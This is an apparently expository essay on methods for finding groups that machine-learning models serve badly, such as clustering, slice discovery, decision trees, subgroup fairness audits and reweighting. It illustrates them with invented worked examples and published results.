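The audit came after DUO had used the rule for 11 years, and after journalists and an official investigation had established who was affected. The audit therefore provides no direct evidence that HBAC can reveal an unknown problem before launch.

The same analysis would have been possible in 2012, though, because it needs the rule and the students' education, age and address, but not the results of any investigation. DUO could have applied the rule to its existing students, found the cluster in which half would be high-risk, and asked Statistics Netherlands who they were. To use a metric that depends on true outcomes, such as the false positive rate, DUO would first have had to investigate a random sample of students.

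### When the recorded features give no clue

HBAC worked on the student data because education and distance were correlated with background. If a badly served group is spread evenly across all the recorded features, clustering on those features cannot find it. Suppose a speech recogniser misunderstands 30% of people with a certain accent and 5% of everyone else, and people with that accent make up a tenth of the users in every city, age band and type of phone. Every cluster will then have an error rate of about 7.5%, and HBAC will not find the badly served group. Finding no significant clusters is therefore weak evidence of fairness, unless there is reason to think the features are related to the groups that matter.

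Not every significant cluster is a case of discrimination. A fraud check that flags some customers more often may be working as intended. Algorithm Audit therefore has experts assess the clusters in their legal and social context, according to *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In an earlier case, six experts reviewed the clusters that the tool had found in the results of a classifier for disinformation on Twitter.

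The experts first need to find out who is in the cluster. A public body can ask the statistics office, as DUO did. A company in the EU may be able to use the Article 4a exception to ask a sample of its users about their background, and a cluster makes that request much narrower. If people from a minority made up 41% of one cluster and 10% of another, about 27 randomly chosen people from each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of a few percentage points in the model's error rate takes hundreds of people from each group.

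## How does clustering compare with other ways of finding badly served users?

Merging starts from a list of groups, and the analyst who draws up the list may leave out the combination of attributes that matters. Other methods search for badly served people instead of summarising results for known groups. An invented example shows how they differ. A bank's app checks whether a customer's selfie matches the photo on their identity card, and it wrongly rejects 10% of 8,000 genuine customers. The bank knows each customer's age and type of phone, and there are 2,000 customers in each combination:

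| Wrongly rejected | New phone | Old phone | All phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 50 and over | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| All ages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Neither attribute shows a problem by itself. The merging algorithm returns two clusters, with error rates of 5% and 15%, if the analyst gives it the four combinations, but only one cluster if the analyst gives it just the two age groups. Combining every recorded attribute doesn't work in general, because 20 yes-or-no attributes form over a million combinations, far more than the number of customers in the bank's test set. A search can instead use two of the attributes and ignore the other 18.

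### Clustering people by their features

FairVis, the auditing tool by Cabrera and colleagues, gives each value of each attribute its own column of zeros and ones and runs k-means on the result. To describe a cluster, it calculates the entropy of each attribute within it:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of the cluster's members with a particular value and the sum runs over all values. Entropy is zero if everyone has the same value and highest if the values are equally common. FairVis lists the attributes with the lowest entropy first, then lets the user sort the clusters by a metric such as false positive rate.

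K-means forms the clusters without using the errors. With two clusters, it would divide the bank's customers by age or by phone, since both divisions fit the features equally well. Either way, both clusters would have an error rate of 10%, and each would mix well-served and badly served people. Four clusters would reveal the problem, but only because the example has two attributes. With 18 more, k-means might divide people mainly by attributes unrelated to the errors, a weakness it shares with HBAC.

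FairVis can still find groups that an analyst would not have thought of. Cabrera and colleagues applied it to the COMPAS data, where they expected a high false positive rate for African-American men and found one of 43%, compared with an average of about 29%. The fifth cluster in the ranking was mostly white women charged with a felony, and its false positive rate was 39%.

That cluster had 249 members, about 137 of whom did not reoffend, so the standard error of its false positive rate is about 4 points. A gap of 10 points has a p-value of about 0.016, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for as few as five clusters. FairVis lets users hide small clusters but doesn't test whether differences could be due to chance. Cabrera and colleagues had not measured whether the suggested groups are the ones users consider important.

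### Searching combinations of attributes

Slice Finder, the tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), looks for subsets of the data, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors. According to the paper, which considers clustering as a baseline, clusters are hard to interpret and their number is hard to choose. Slice Finder instead describes each slice by a short list of conditions, such as "under 50 and old phone", and reports it only if the performance gap is large enough and statistically significant.

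One version of Slice Finder builds a decision tree. The other checks each condition on its own, then pairs of conditions, then longer combinations. In the bank example, this second version would check four conditions individually, find nothing, and then find the two pairs with an error rate of 15%.

With 20 attributes of ten values each, there are 200 single conditions, 19,000 pairs and 1.14 million triples to check. Most of these checks are unnecessary, because adding a condition can only remove people from a slice. If too few people have old phones, there is no need to check people under 50 who have old phones. *AutoSlicer* (2022) skips such combinations and any that lie inside a slice it has already reported.

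Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, use limits on size and error to rule out combinations that can't be among the worst. This makes an exact search feasible even on large datasets with many attributes. SliceLine ranks slices by a score that rewards high error and penalises small size:

score = α × (slice's error / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (all users / users in slice − 1).

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, not the error tolerance in the merging algorithm. SliceLine reports only slices with a positive score. Each badly served group in the bank example has 1.5 times the average error and a quarter of the customers. With α = 0.9, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.15, so SliceLine reports it. With α = 0.6, its score is −0.9, so SliceLine reports nothing. At this α, SliceLine would report a group of that size only if its error rate were above 30%.

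The score doesn't account for chance, so a small test set can produce positive scores even if the model serves everyone equally well. The reported slices can also overlap. For example, "old phone and under 50" and "old phone and lives in a city" may describe mostly the same people.

### Splitting with a tree

Decision trees, such as Causal Tree, divide users into segments that never overlap. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a kind of tree that test designers use to check whether exam questions are unfairly hard for some groups. Unlike SliceLine, it can use age in years instead of age bands and can distinguish two kinds of error.

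Suppose a model marks essays on a scale from 1 to 4. For each essay, the residual is the model's mark minus the correct one. Three groups of writers might have these results:

| Group | Average residual | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The model marks group B too low and group C erratically. Debelak calls the first problem bias and the second variance. The mean squared error is the square of the average residual plus the variance, so it doesn't distinguish B from C, and merging groups on this metric would put them in the same cluster. Debelak suggests that bias may require a change in how the model is trained, while variance often means the group had too little good data.

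FairTree's main test for bias works like this for an attribute such as age:

1. Sort the *n* essays by the writer's age.
2. Subtract the overall average from each residual.
3. Add up the results from the youngest writer onwards, and divide each running total by σ√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals.
4. Find the point where the total is furthest from zero.

If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero and goes beyond 1.358 in either direction only 5% of the time. If the model marks younger writers too low, the total falls steadily until it reaches the age at which the problem stops. With 500 essays, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 0.2-mark shift halfway through the list, the total's greatest distance from zero is typically about 2.2. FairTree runs the same test on the squared residuals to detect a difference in variance. It applies a Bonferroni correction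 for the number of attributes, splits where the evidence is strongest, and repeats the procedure in each part.

The separation is less clear for yes-or-no predictions, where the average residual is the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. The two kinds of mistake can cancel, so a group with many of both would appear to have a variance problem.

FairTree would also miss the problem in the bank example. The average error is the same for both age groups and both types of phone, so the tree would not make a first split on either attribute and would never test their combinations. If people under 50 with old phones had an error rate of 15% and everyone else had 5%, the averages would differ and the tree could find the group in two splits. FairTree found the right attributes in all 200 datasets in a simulation of this easier kind of problem, where the model penalised only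 boys writing on one topic.

#### FairTree against SliceLine

Debelak compared SliceLine with two versions of FairTree. One uses the running total, and the other a permutation test on the squared errors. The simulated data contained two equal groups whose average residuals differed by a set amount, and five attributes, of which only one was relevant. With 500 essays, the methods reported a difference this often:

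| True difference | FairTree, running total | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine, α = 0.6 | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.2 marks | 94% | 9% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.4 marks | 100% | 88% | 0% | 96% |

With α = 0.9, SliceLine had a false alarm rate of 94% on 100 essays and 3% on 1,000. With the default α of 0.6, it found nothing in any of the 24 combinations of sample size and difference.

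The zeros come from SliceLine's scoring formula. With α = 0.6, a group containing half the essays needs an error at least 67% above average. Even a 0.4-mark difference raises the worse group's squared error only about a fifth above average. The result therefore depends on that setting and on the simulated groups, and it doesn't mean that SliceLine cannot find badly served people.

The type of error matters too. The running total uses signed residuals, while SliceLine received only squared errors, which barely change when marks shift slightly in one direction. FairTree's permutation version also used squared errors and did badly on small shifts. When the groups differed only in variance, SliceLine with α = 0.9 detected the difference in 99% of datasets, compared with 86% for the running total. The simulations are therefore good evidence that signed errors help find bias, but weaker evidence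 that trees are better than searching combinations.

Debelak also took an income model trained on the Adult census data and added a constant error to its predictions for everyone under 25. FairTree detected a change related to age. But when Debelak grouped ages into decades, which put affected and unaffected people in the same group, FairTree placed the break at 35 and SliceLine missed the added errors. Merging groups by age band has the same limitation, because it can't find a boundary that falls inside a band.

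### Clustering images and text

All the methods so far need a table of attributes. The bank may not have recorded what causes the rejections, such as dim lighting in the selfies. Slice discovery methods look for such patterns in the images themselves. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that identify collapsed lungs in X-rays from the chest drain used to treat them. These models often miss the condition in patients without a drain, who still need treatment, and the hospital's records may not show who has a drain.

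Domino works in three steps:

1. A separate, pretrained model turns each image into an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. The same model can turn phrases into embeddings that are comparable with those of images.
2. A mixture model clusters the images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the predictions of the model under examination.
3. Domino averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding matches the result best.

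The second step differs from ordinary clustering in its use of errors. Domino chooses the clusters that make the data most probable, where the contribution of cluster *j* to an image's probability is

P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(label | *j*)^γ × P(prediction | *j*)^γ.

If γ is zero, errors have no influence and the method is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. With a larger γ, images in a cluster are more likely to share the same kind of mistake but may look less alike. With a suitable γ, Domino could put wrongly rejected dim selfies in one cluster and correctly accepted bright ones in another. It could find the bank's age and phone problem only if both age and phone type affect how the selfies look.

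Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. When the model had learned a misleading association, like the one with chest drains, the much simpler method of dividing the images by correct label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering step.

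#### Newer slice discovery methods

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for images that have high error and resemble one another. Their method links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then gives each image *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢℓᵢ* + λ Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*.

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's loss on image *i*, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. The first sum is larger when the chosen images have high loss, and the second is larger when they are linked to one another. The analyst limits the total weight, and the images with the largest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the analyst removes these images and repeats the search.

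Yu and colleagues compared the method with Domino in 886 settings from a public benchmark. The measure was the share of the ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the known slice:

| Why the model did badly on the slice | Domino | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading association | 36% | 47% |
| Few training examples | 53% | 61% |
| Wrong labels | 52% | 61% |

In a separate test on a model that recognises blond hair, the method found a group of blond people for whom the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 76% for all blond people. All the images that Yu and colleagues sampled from this group showed men.

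Every setting in these benchmarks contains a known problem, so the benchmarks don't measure false alarms. Yu and colleagues' method always returns the worst slice it can find, even if the model serves everyone equally well, so analysts need to check the slice on new images.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first predict readable concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then base the final answer on them. Its method clusters only the images the model got wrong, using the concepts the model predicted. On four datasets, 78% to 100% of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the known slice, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino and 5% to 21% for ordinary k-means on the embeddings.

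The k-means result is the best available evidence that clustering without regard to a model's errors works poorly, although it comes from images and FairVis uses tables. Konforti and colleagues think their method's advantage probably comes from leaving out the images the model got right. The method requires concept labels and a model built to use them, so it wouldn't work on most existing models.

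### Auditing a very large family of groups

The bank example is a case of what Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call fairness gerrymandering, where a model looks fair on every attribute separately but treats some combinations badly. In their example, a model accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women.

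*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against them. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge feared that protected classes would proliferate.

Kearns and colleagues ask whether any group in a very large family is badly treated. The family might contain every combination of protected attributes, or every group that a weighted sum of attributes and a cut-off can define. It can't contain every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They call a model γ-fair if every group in the family satisfies

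group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ.

This γ is unrelated to the γ in Domino. For false positive rates, the share counts only group members whose true answer is "no". In the bank example, each of the four groups has a value of 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. A group with 1% of the customers and an error rate of 70% would have a value of 0.006, so the definition can overlook a small group that the model serves very badly.

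Because groups are weighted by size, enough data brings the measured values close to the true ones for all groups in the family at once. The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the family is, not directly on how many groups it contains. For *d* protected attributes that are either present or absent, there are 2*ᵈ* groups, but the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to *d*.

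#### Why the search is hard

Computing time is the main obstacle. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is essentially as hard as finding a simple rule that predicts better than chance when no rule fits the data perfectly, which is a known problem in learning theory.

Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants, including 70% of a group that makes up a quarter of them. It must then accept 43.3% of the rest. Someone who guessed "accepted" for everyone in the group and "rejected" for everyone else would be right 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 56.7% = 60% of the time, instead of 50%. When a model accepts half of all applicants and accepts the group more often than the rest, this accuracy is always 50% plus twice the group's value in the formula above, here 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the model accepts the group less often, reversing the guesses gives the same accuracy. The group with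 the largest value therefore gives the best rule of this kind for predicting the model's decisions, and an efficient way to find the group would also find the rule.

Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently find badly treated groups in every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Hsu and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if the attributes follow bell curves and each group's boundary passes through the centre of the data. If the boundary can lie anywhere, even telling whether a badly treated group exists is hard.

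These results concern the worst case, and real data may be easier. As a shortcut, Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes, then define a group from the result. They tried this on data about 1,994 American communities, with 18 attributes related mostly to race. The most accurate model for predicting which communities had high crime had an error of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025. That level of unfairness could arise, for example, if a group of low-crime communities made up a tenth of the data and had a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average.

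Hsu and colleagues point out that the regression shortcut is not guaranteed to find a harmed group. It fails in the bank example, where a linear regression of the errors on age and phone type gives both attributes a coefficient of zero because neither is related to the errors by itself. The auditor would find no badly served group, although simply checking the four combinations reveals two.

### Choosing between the methods

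The methods differ in what they need and what they produce:

| Method | Input | Can groups overlap? | Protection against chance findings | Readability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Known groups, with a rate and standard error for each | No | Proven limit on false alarms if the tests use fresh data | A list of groups, which may have little in common | Low, even with thousands of groups |
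| FairVis | Table of attributes | No | None | Typical values, with exceptions | Moderate; slow with millions of people |
| Slice Finder and SliceLine | Table of attributes, with numbers in bands | Yes, except in Slice Finder's tree version | Significance tests in Slice Finder, none in SliceLine | Short, exact conditions | Grows quickly with the number of conditions |
| FairTree | Table of attributes; numbers need no bands | No | Corrected test at each split | A tree of exact conditions | Low with the running total |
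| Domino and similar methods | Images, text or signals, and a pretrained model | Usually not | None | Depends on the images or on a generated phrase | An embedding for every case |
| Kearns and colleagues' audit | Protected attributes | Yes | Accurate estimates for the whole family with enough data, but no guarantee of finding the worst group | Hard to read if a group is a weighted sum | Low with regression, potentially enormous for an exact search |

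No published test seems to compare merging with any of these methods. Cabrera and colleagues explain how FairVis differs from Slice Finder but don't compare their results, and Debelak left Slice Finder out of the simulations after finding no working software for it. Existing comparisons either cover similar methods, such as Domino and its successors, or use only a few settings, as with FairTree and SliceLine.

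The choice of method depends mostly on the data and the question. Merging suits a team that already knows which groups it cares about and has too many results to read. A team that suspects the model performs poorly for some unknown combination of attributes should search combinations, because a tree or a regression can miss a problem like the bank's. If the recorded attributes are unlikely to explain the errors, only a method that examines the images or text can help.

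A team can also use a search to choose the groups for merging. In the bank example, SliceLine with α = 0.9 would pick out age and type of phone from 20 attributes. The team could then form four groups from the combinations of these two attributes and run the merging on data the search had not used. Merging would show that the two badly served groups have similar error rates, and the fresh data would guard against attributes SliceLine had picked by chance.

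## What does a cluster tell us about the cause?

A team that finds a badly served cluster will want to know why the model does badly there so that it can decide what to change. Sepehri and DiCiccio call their clusters "readily interpretable, and often actionable", and they are easier to interpret and act on than a full table of results. For example, if the worst of three clusters contains every age band from 55 up, developers can recruit people in those bands for testing or check how many of them are in the training data.

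Sepehri and DiCiccio also use "interpretable" in a narrower sense. In the welcome-email experiment, they prefer their own clusters to those from a Gaussian mixture because two cut-offs on the treatment effect separate theirs, while the mixture's clusters overlap. Those cut-offs describe the results rather than the people, so a cluster has a natural name only if its groups share something besides similar rates.

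### One cluster with two causes

In this invented example, developers test a voice assistant on 1,000 people for each combination of region and phone. The table shows how often it misunderstands them:

| | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Wales | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Northern Ireland | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Scotland | 15% | 15% | 25% |

The assistant has two problems. Its training recordings included few Scottish accents, and phone C has a poor microphone. Scots with phone C are affected by both. The merging algorithm returns three clusters, with error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. The 15% cluster contains both Scots with phone A or B and phone C owners from everywhere else, because the two groups have the same error rate, though for different reasons.

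If the developers add Scottish recordings and bring the error rate for Scots with phones A and B down to 5%, the rate for the whole 15% cluster falls to 11%. The recordings have then completely solved one of two problems and left the other unsolved, although the cluster's average makes this look like a partial solution to a single problem.

Each cause also affects two clusters, since Scots with phone C form their own cluster. Similarly, *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing a model's errors on one slice of image data also improved its accuracy on overlapping slices, which suggests that the slices shared a weakness.

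### Describing a cluster

The simplest way to describe a cluster is to compare its members' attributes with everyone else's. For the 15% cluster, this gives:

| Attribute | Share of the cluster | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Scotland | 40% | 25% |
| Has phone C | 60% | 33% |

The cluster contains no Scots with phone C, though someone reading this table could easily conclude that they are its typical members. Both shares are correct, but they don't show which attributes occur together. Anything more common in Scotland, such as Scottish surnames, will also be more common in the cluster, whether or not it affects the errors. If the analyst compares another 50 attributes unrelated to region or phone, two or three will probably differ significantly by chance.

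A small decision tree, fitted afterwards to predict who is in the cluster, describes it better. The tree would split on phone C first and then on Scotland, giving the exact rule "phone C outside Scotland, or phone A or B in Scotland". The two branches may reflect two separate problems.

But an exact description can suggest the wrong cause. Suppose phone C's microphone is fine, and the errors come from an old version of the app that the manufacturer preinstalls. If the data don't include the app version, the tree will be the same as before, and the developers may waste months filtering out noise. If the data do include it and nearly all owners of phone C have the old version, the tree could split on either attribute, depending on small differences in the sample. To tell the two causes apart, the developers need to test the model on people who break the pattern, such as owners of phone C who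 have updated the app.

For images and text, some tools use a separate model to describe a cluster, which adds another source of error. Konforti and colleagues give the example of a slice of women whom a model had misclassified as men. One tool's keywords for the slice included "native", and those from another tool, Domino, included "man". Konforti and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions are wrong.

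### Do people's explanations hold up?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can correctly describe where a model fails after looking at slices. The participants were 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study used those of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

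The researchers prepared 60 slices of 20 photographs each. Twenty slices came from Domino and 20 from PlaneSpot. Like Domino, PlaneSpot uses the model's errors to help cluster images, but it uses the model's own internal representation of the images. The other 20 slices were a baseline of randomly chosen photographs in which the model had missed the object. Each participant saw 12 slices, without knowing where they came from, and wrote a hypothesis for each, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

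To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched the test photographs of the same object for ones that matched the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of that object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 hypotheses, of which 70, or 51%, were correct:

| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
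|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only Domino was significantly better than the baseline, and even with it about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. The percentages depend on how the researchers found matching photographs and chose the comparison sample. The overall share of correct hypotheses was 37% with one alternative procedure and 68% with another, but the three sources ranked in the same order.

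Slices that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the participant's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes, and the same share of giraffes in the 200 photographs that also show people. It then misses the giraffe in 40 photographs with people, enough to fill a slice of 20. Anyone who sees that slice would probably blame the people, although the model does no worse when people are present.

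The merging algorithm avoids this problem because its clusters contain everyone in each group, not just those for whom the model was wrong. But the problem comes back if an analyst gives a cluster a name that also covers people outside it. For example, "Scots and owners of phone C" would describe everyone in the 15% cluster, but also the Scots with phone C, who are in the 25% cluster.

Participants also often disagreed. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different descriptions for 30%. In a pilot study, participants often named two groups for one slice, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes beside a striped animal. The main study asked for a single group instead, so it can't show how often a slice mixed two problems. Specialists who know their data well might do better than students looking at everyday photographs.

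A team should therefore treat the name of a cluster as a hypothesis and test it on every case that fits. This is hard if no recorded attribute matches the name. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe a developer who suspects that a filter for abusive comments misjudges texts related to Muslims. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Their tool uses a language model to check whether each text fits the description. They tested it on 26 known groups of texts. The model being evaluated did significantly worse than average on seven of them. The tool's selections were imperfect but good enough to identify all seven, with one false alarm. Checking 6,000 texts against one description cost less than $2.

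*GH-ESD* (2025) proposes a graded version of this test for images. The method scores how well each case fits a description, rather than deciding yes or no, then checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. For example, if background noise causes a voice assistant's errors, noisier recordings should produce more of them.

### "Wrong for the same reason"

Another approach is to cluster errors by their cause. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) requires the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". Its example is a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays and is then used at a new hospital. Some errors may occur because the model learned to rely on a pattern left by the first hospital's scanner. Others may involve kinds of patients whom the first hospital never treated. These two kinds of error belong in separate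 slices, even if the error rates are the same.

To measure whether two errors have the same reason, Wang and colleagues look at which training examples contributed to them. The influence of a training example on a test case is roughly how much the model's loss on the test case would change if the developers removed the example and retrained the model. Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so they use an estimate:

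influence = *g*′ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*.

Here *g* is the gradient for the test case, a list of how much its loss changes as each model parameter changes. *g*′ is the same list for the training example. The matrix *H* describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Two errors count as having the same reason if every training example has a similar influence on both.

With a million training examples, each test case would have a million influences. Wang and colleagues compress these into an influence embedding, a list of numbers that is typically 100 long. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives approximately the influence of one example on the other. They then run k-means on the test cases' embeddings.

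The formula is easier to understand if only the model's last layer counts. Two cases then tend to end up in the same slice if this product is large:

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × [*x* · *x*′].

The vector *y* has a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for the other answers, *p* contains the model's probabilities, and *x* is the model's internal representation of the case. Each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose two patients have fractures, and the model gives them fracture probabilities of 10% and 20%. With "fracture" listed first, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9) for the first patient and (0.8, −0.8) for the second, so the first bracket is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. For a healthy patient given a 90% probability of a fracture, *y* − *p* is (−0.9, 0.9), and the first bracket with the first patient is −1.62. The method therefore tends to separate missed fractures from false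 alarms even if the X-rays look alike, and it groups missed fractures together only if the model represents them similarly.

On a benchmark with known slices, this method was more precise than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and type of problem. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the known problems, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of the problems it reported were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

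One slice from a large set of photographs contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that did most to cause the model's errors on this slice all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. The errors therefore seem to share a cause, even though the slice looks like a random mixture. The people in the voice assistant's 15% cluster, by contrast, shared an error rate but not a cause. In another case, a model had an accuracy of 3% on a slice of 139 news articles. Most were labelled "science and technology", and the model had classified them as business. They were about the business of technology companies, so many of the labels were probably wrong.

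Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a cause they had planted. They added an artificial signal, such as a tag or a stripe, to all the training X-rays from one age class, so the model learned to associate the signal with that class. In the worst slice the method found, the patients belonged to this class, and around 80% of the most harmful training examples carried the signal.

A person still has to work out which feature of the harmful training examples matters. The method also requires the training data and the model's parameters, which outside auditors rarely have. And if the problem is missing data, as with the Scottish accents, the missing recordings can't appear among the most harmful training examples.

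An analyst can test causes more directly in the models that Konforti and colleagues study. These models base their answers on readable concepts, so the analyst can switch a concept on or off and see how the answer changes. One slice contained land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. The model had also wrongly classified these birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. A water background alone did not explain the mistakes, because the model was right about roughly 80% of land birds in front of water. In other slices the model identified all the main concepts correctly and still gave the wrong answer, usually because that combination was rare in the training data. This lets an analyst distinguish a misread image from a rare combination, but only if the list of concepts includes the relevant one.

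### Harder cases or a worse model?

A group can also have a high error rate because its cases are harder to predict. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several ways in which groups differ:

- Covariate shift: the mix of cases differs, but people with the same record have the same risk in every group.
- Outcome shift: people with the same record have different risks in different groups.
- Label shift: the outcome is more common in some groups, but people with the same outcome have similar records in every group.

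Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways. To find out how much of a gap comes from the mix of cases, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its mix matches the group's, then compare its error rate with the group's.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and its developers test it on 1,000 patients from each of ten regions. Patients with many earlier hospital stays are harder to predict. The table shows the number of patients, with the error rate in brackets:

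| Stays in the previous year | All ten regions | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 (5%) | 300 (5%) | 700 (14%) | 900 (9%) |
| One or two | 2,000 (15%) | 300 (15%) | 200 (24%) | 100 (14%) |
| Three or more | 1,000 (30%) | 400 (30%) | 100 (34%) | 0 |
| **All patients** | 10,000 (9.5%) | 1,000 (18%) | 1,000 (18%) | 1,000 (9.5%) |

The North and the South have the same error rate, so the merging algorithm would put them in one cluster. If the other seven regions all have error rates of about 7%, the East would join those seven in the better-served cluster.

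For the comparison with the North, each patient in the whole population gets a weight equal to the share of patients with a similar history who live in the North. That is 300/7,000 = 0.043 for patients with no earlier stays, 300/2,000 = 0.15 for those with one or two, and 400/1,000 = 0.4 for the rest. The model made 350, 300 and 300 errors in the three rows, so the weighted error rate is

(350 × 0.043 + 300 × 0.15 + 300 × 0.4) / 1,000 = (15 + 45 + 120) / 1,000 = 18%.

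The denominator is the sum of all the weights, which always equals the number of patients in the region. The same calculation for the other two regions gives:

| Region | Measured error rate | Whole population with the region's mix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| South | 18% | 9.5% | 8.5 points |
| East | 9.5% | 6% | 3.5 points |

The North's high error rate comes entirely from having more patients with many earlier stays. The South has the same mix of patients as the whole population, but the model does worse on every kind of patient there. The East's error rate is average, which is a problem because its patients should be easier to predict than average.

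An analyst can also run the merging algorithm on these gaps instead of the error rates. Like an error rate, the gap for a merged group is the size-weighted average of its parts' gaps, so it is merge-invariant. The North would join the seven other regions, and the South and the East would stay separate from them. The gaps are not quite independent, because they all use the same population rates, but this matters little when each group is a small part of the population.

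#### What to hold constant

The number of hospital stays is only one of the model's inputs. To account for all of them, Pfohl and colleagues train a second model to estimate the probability that a person with a given record belongs to the group, and use it as the weight. This removes the gap if the groups differ only in their mix of cases and the first model doesn't use group membership.

Under label shift, the analyst should hold the outcome constant instead. Two groups with the same false positive and false negative rates can have different error rates only because more patients return to hospital in one of them. Giving both groups the same share of returning patients makes the error rates equal. Holding the risk score constant tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

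Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. When the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained a good part of the gaps in performance. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding each person's race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with similar records in different groups had different chances of having public insurance.

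Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain differences in income and health between groups (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024). In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), Singh, Xia and colleagues apply the idea to models that perform worse in a new setting. They first test whether any subgroup's performance has dropped unacceptably, then look for the variables whose changes explain the drop.

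A model may still have room to improve even if a gap disappears after reweighting. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison can't separate cases inherently hard to predict from cases the model handles badly. A 30% error rate may be the lowest any model could reach for patients with three or more stays, or the training data may have contained few such patients, in which case a better model is possible and would benefit the North most. The South's remaining gap could arise, for example, because its hospitals keep less complete records or because its patients have less access to follow-up care, which changes their risk of returning.

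#### When equal performance is the wrong standard

Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, because even the best possible model generally has different error rates for different groups. If 30% is the lowest possible error rate for patients with three or more stays, the developers may only be able to equalise error rates across the regions by making the model worse for people outside the North. In the East, by contrast, the model's error rate equals the average, but it could probably be lower.

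Comparing a group's performance with the best achievable for that group makes more sense. Nobody knows this limit exactly, but developers can look for room to improve by adding group membership to the model's inputs or training a separate model for the group. If predictions for the South improve, the original model was missing something about patients there. If they don't, the group may have too little data to train on, or the records may lack the information needed for better predictions.

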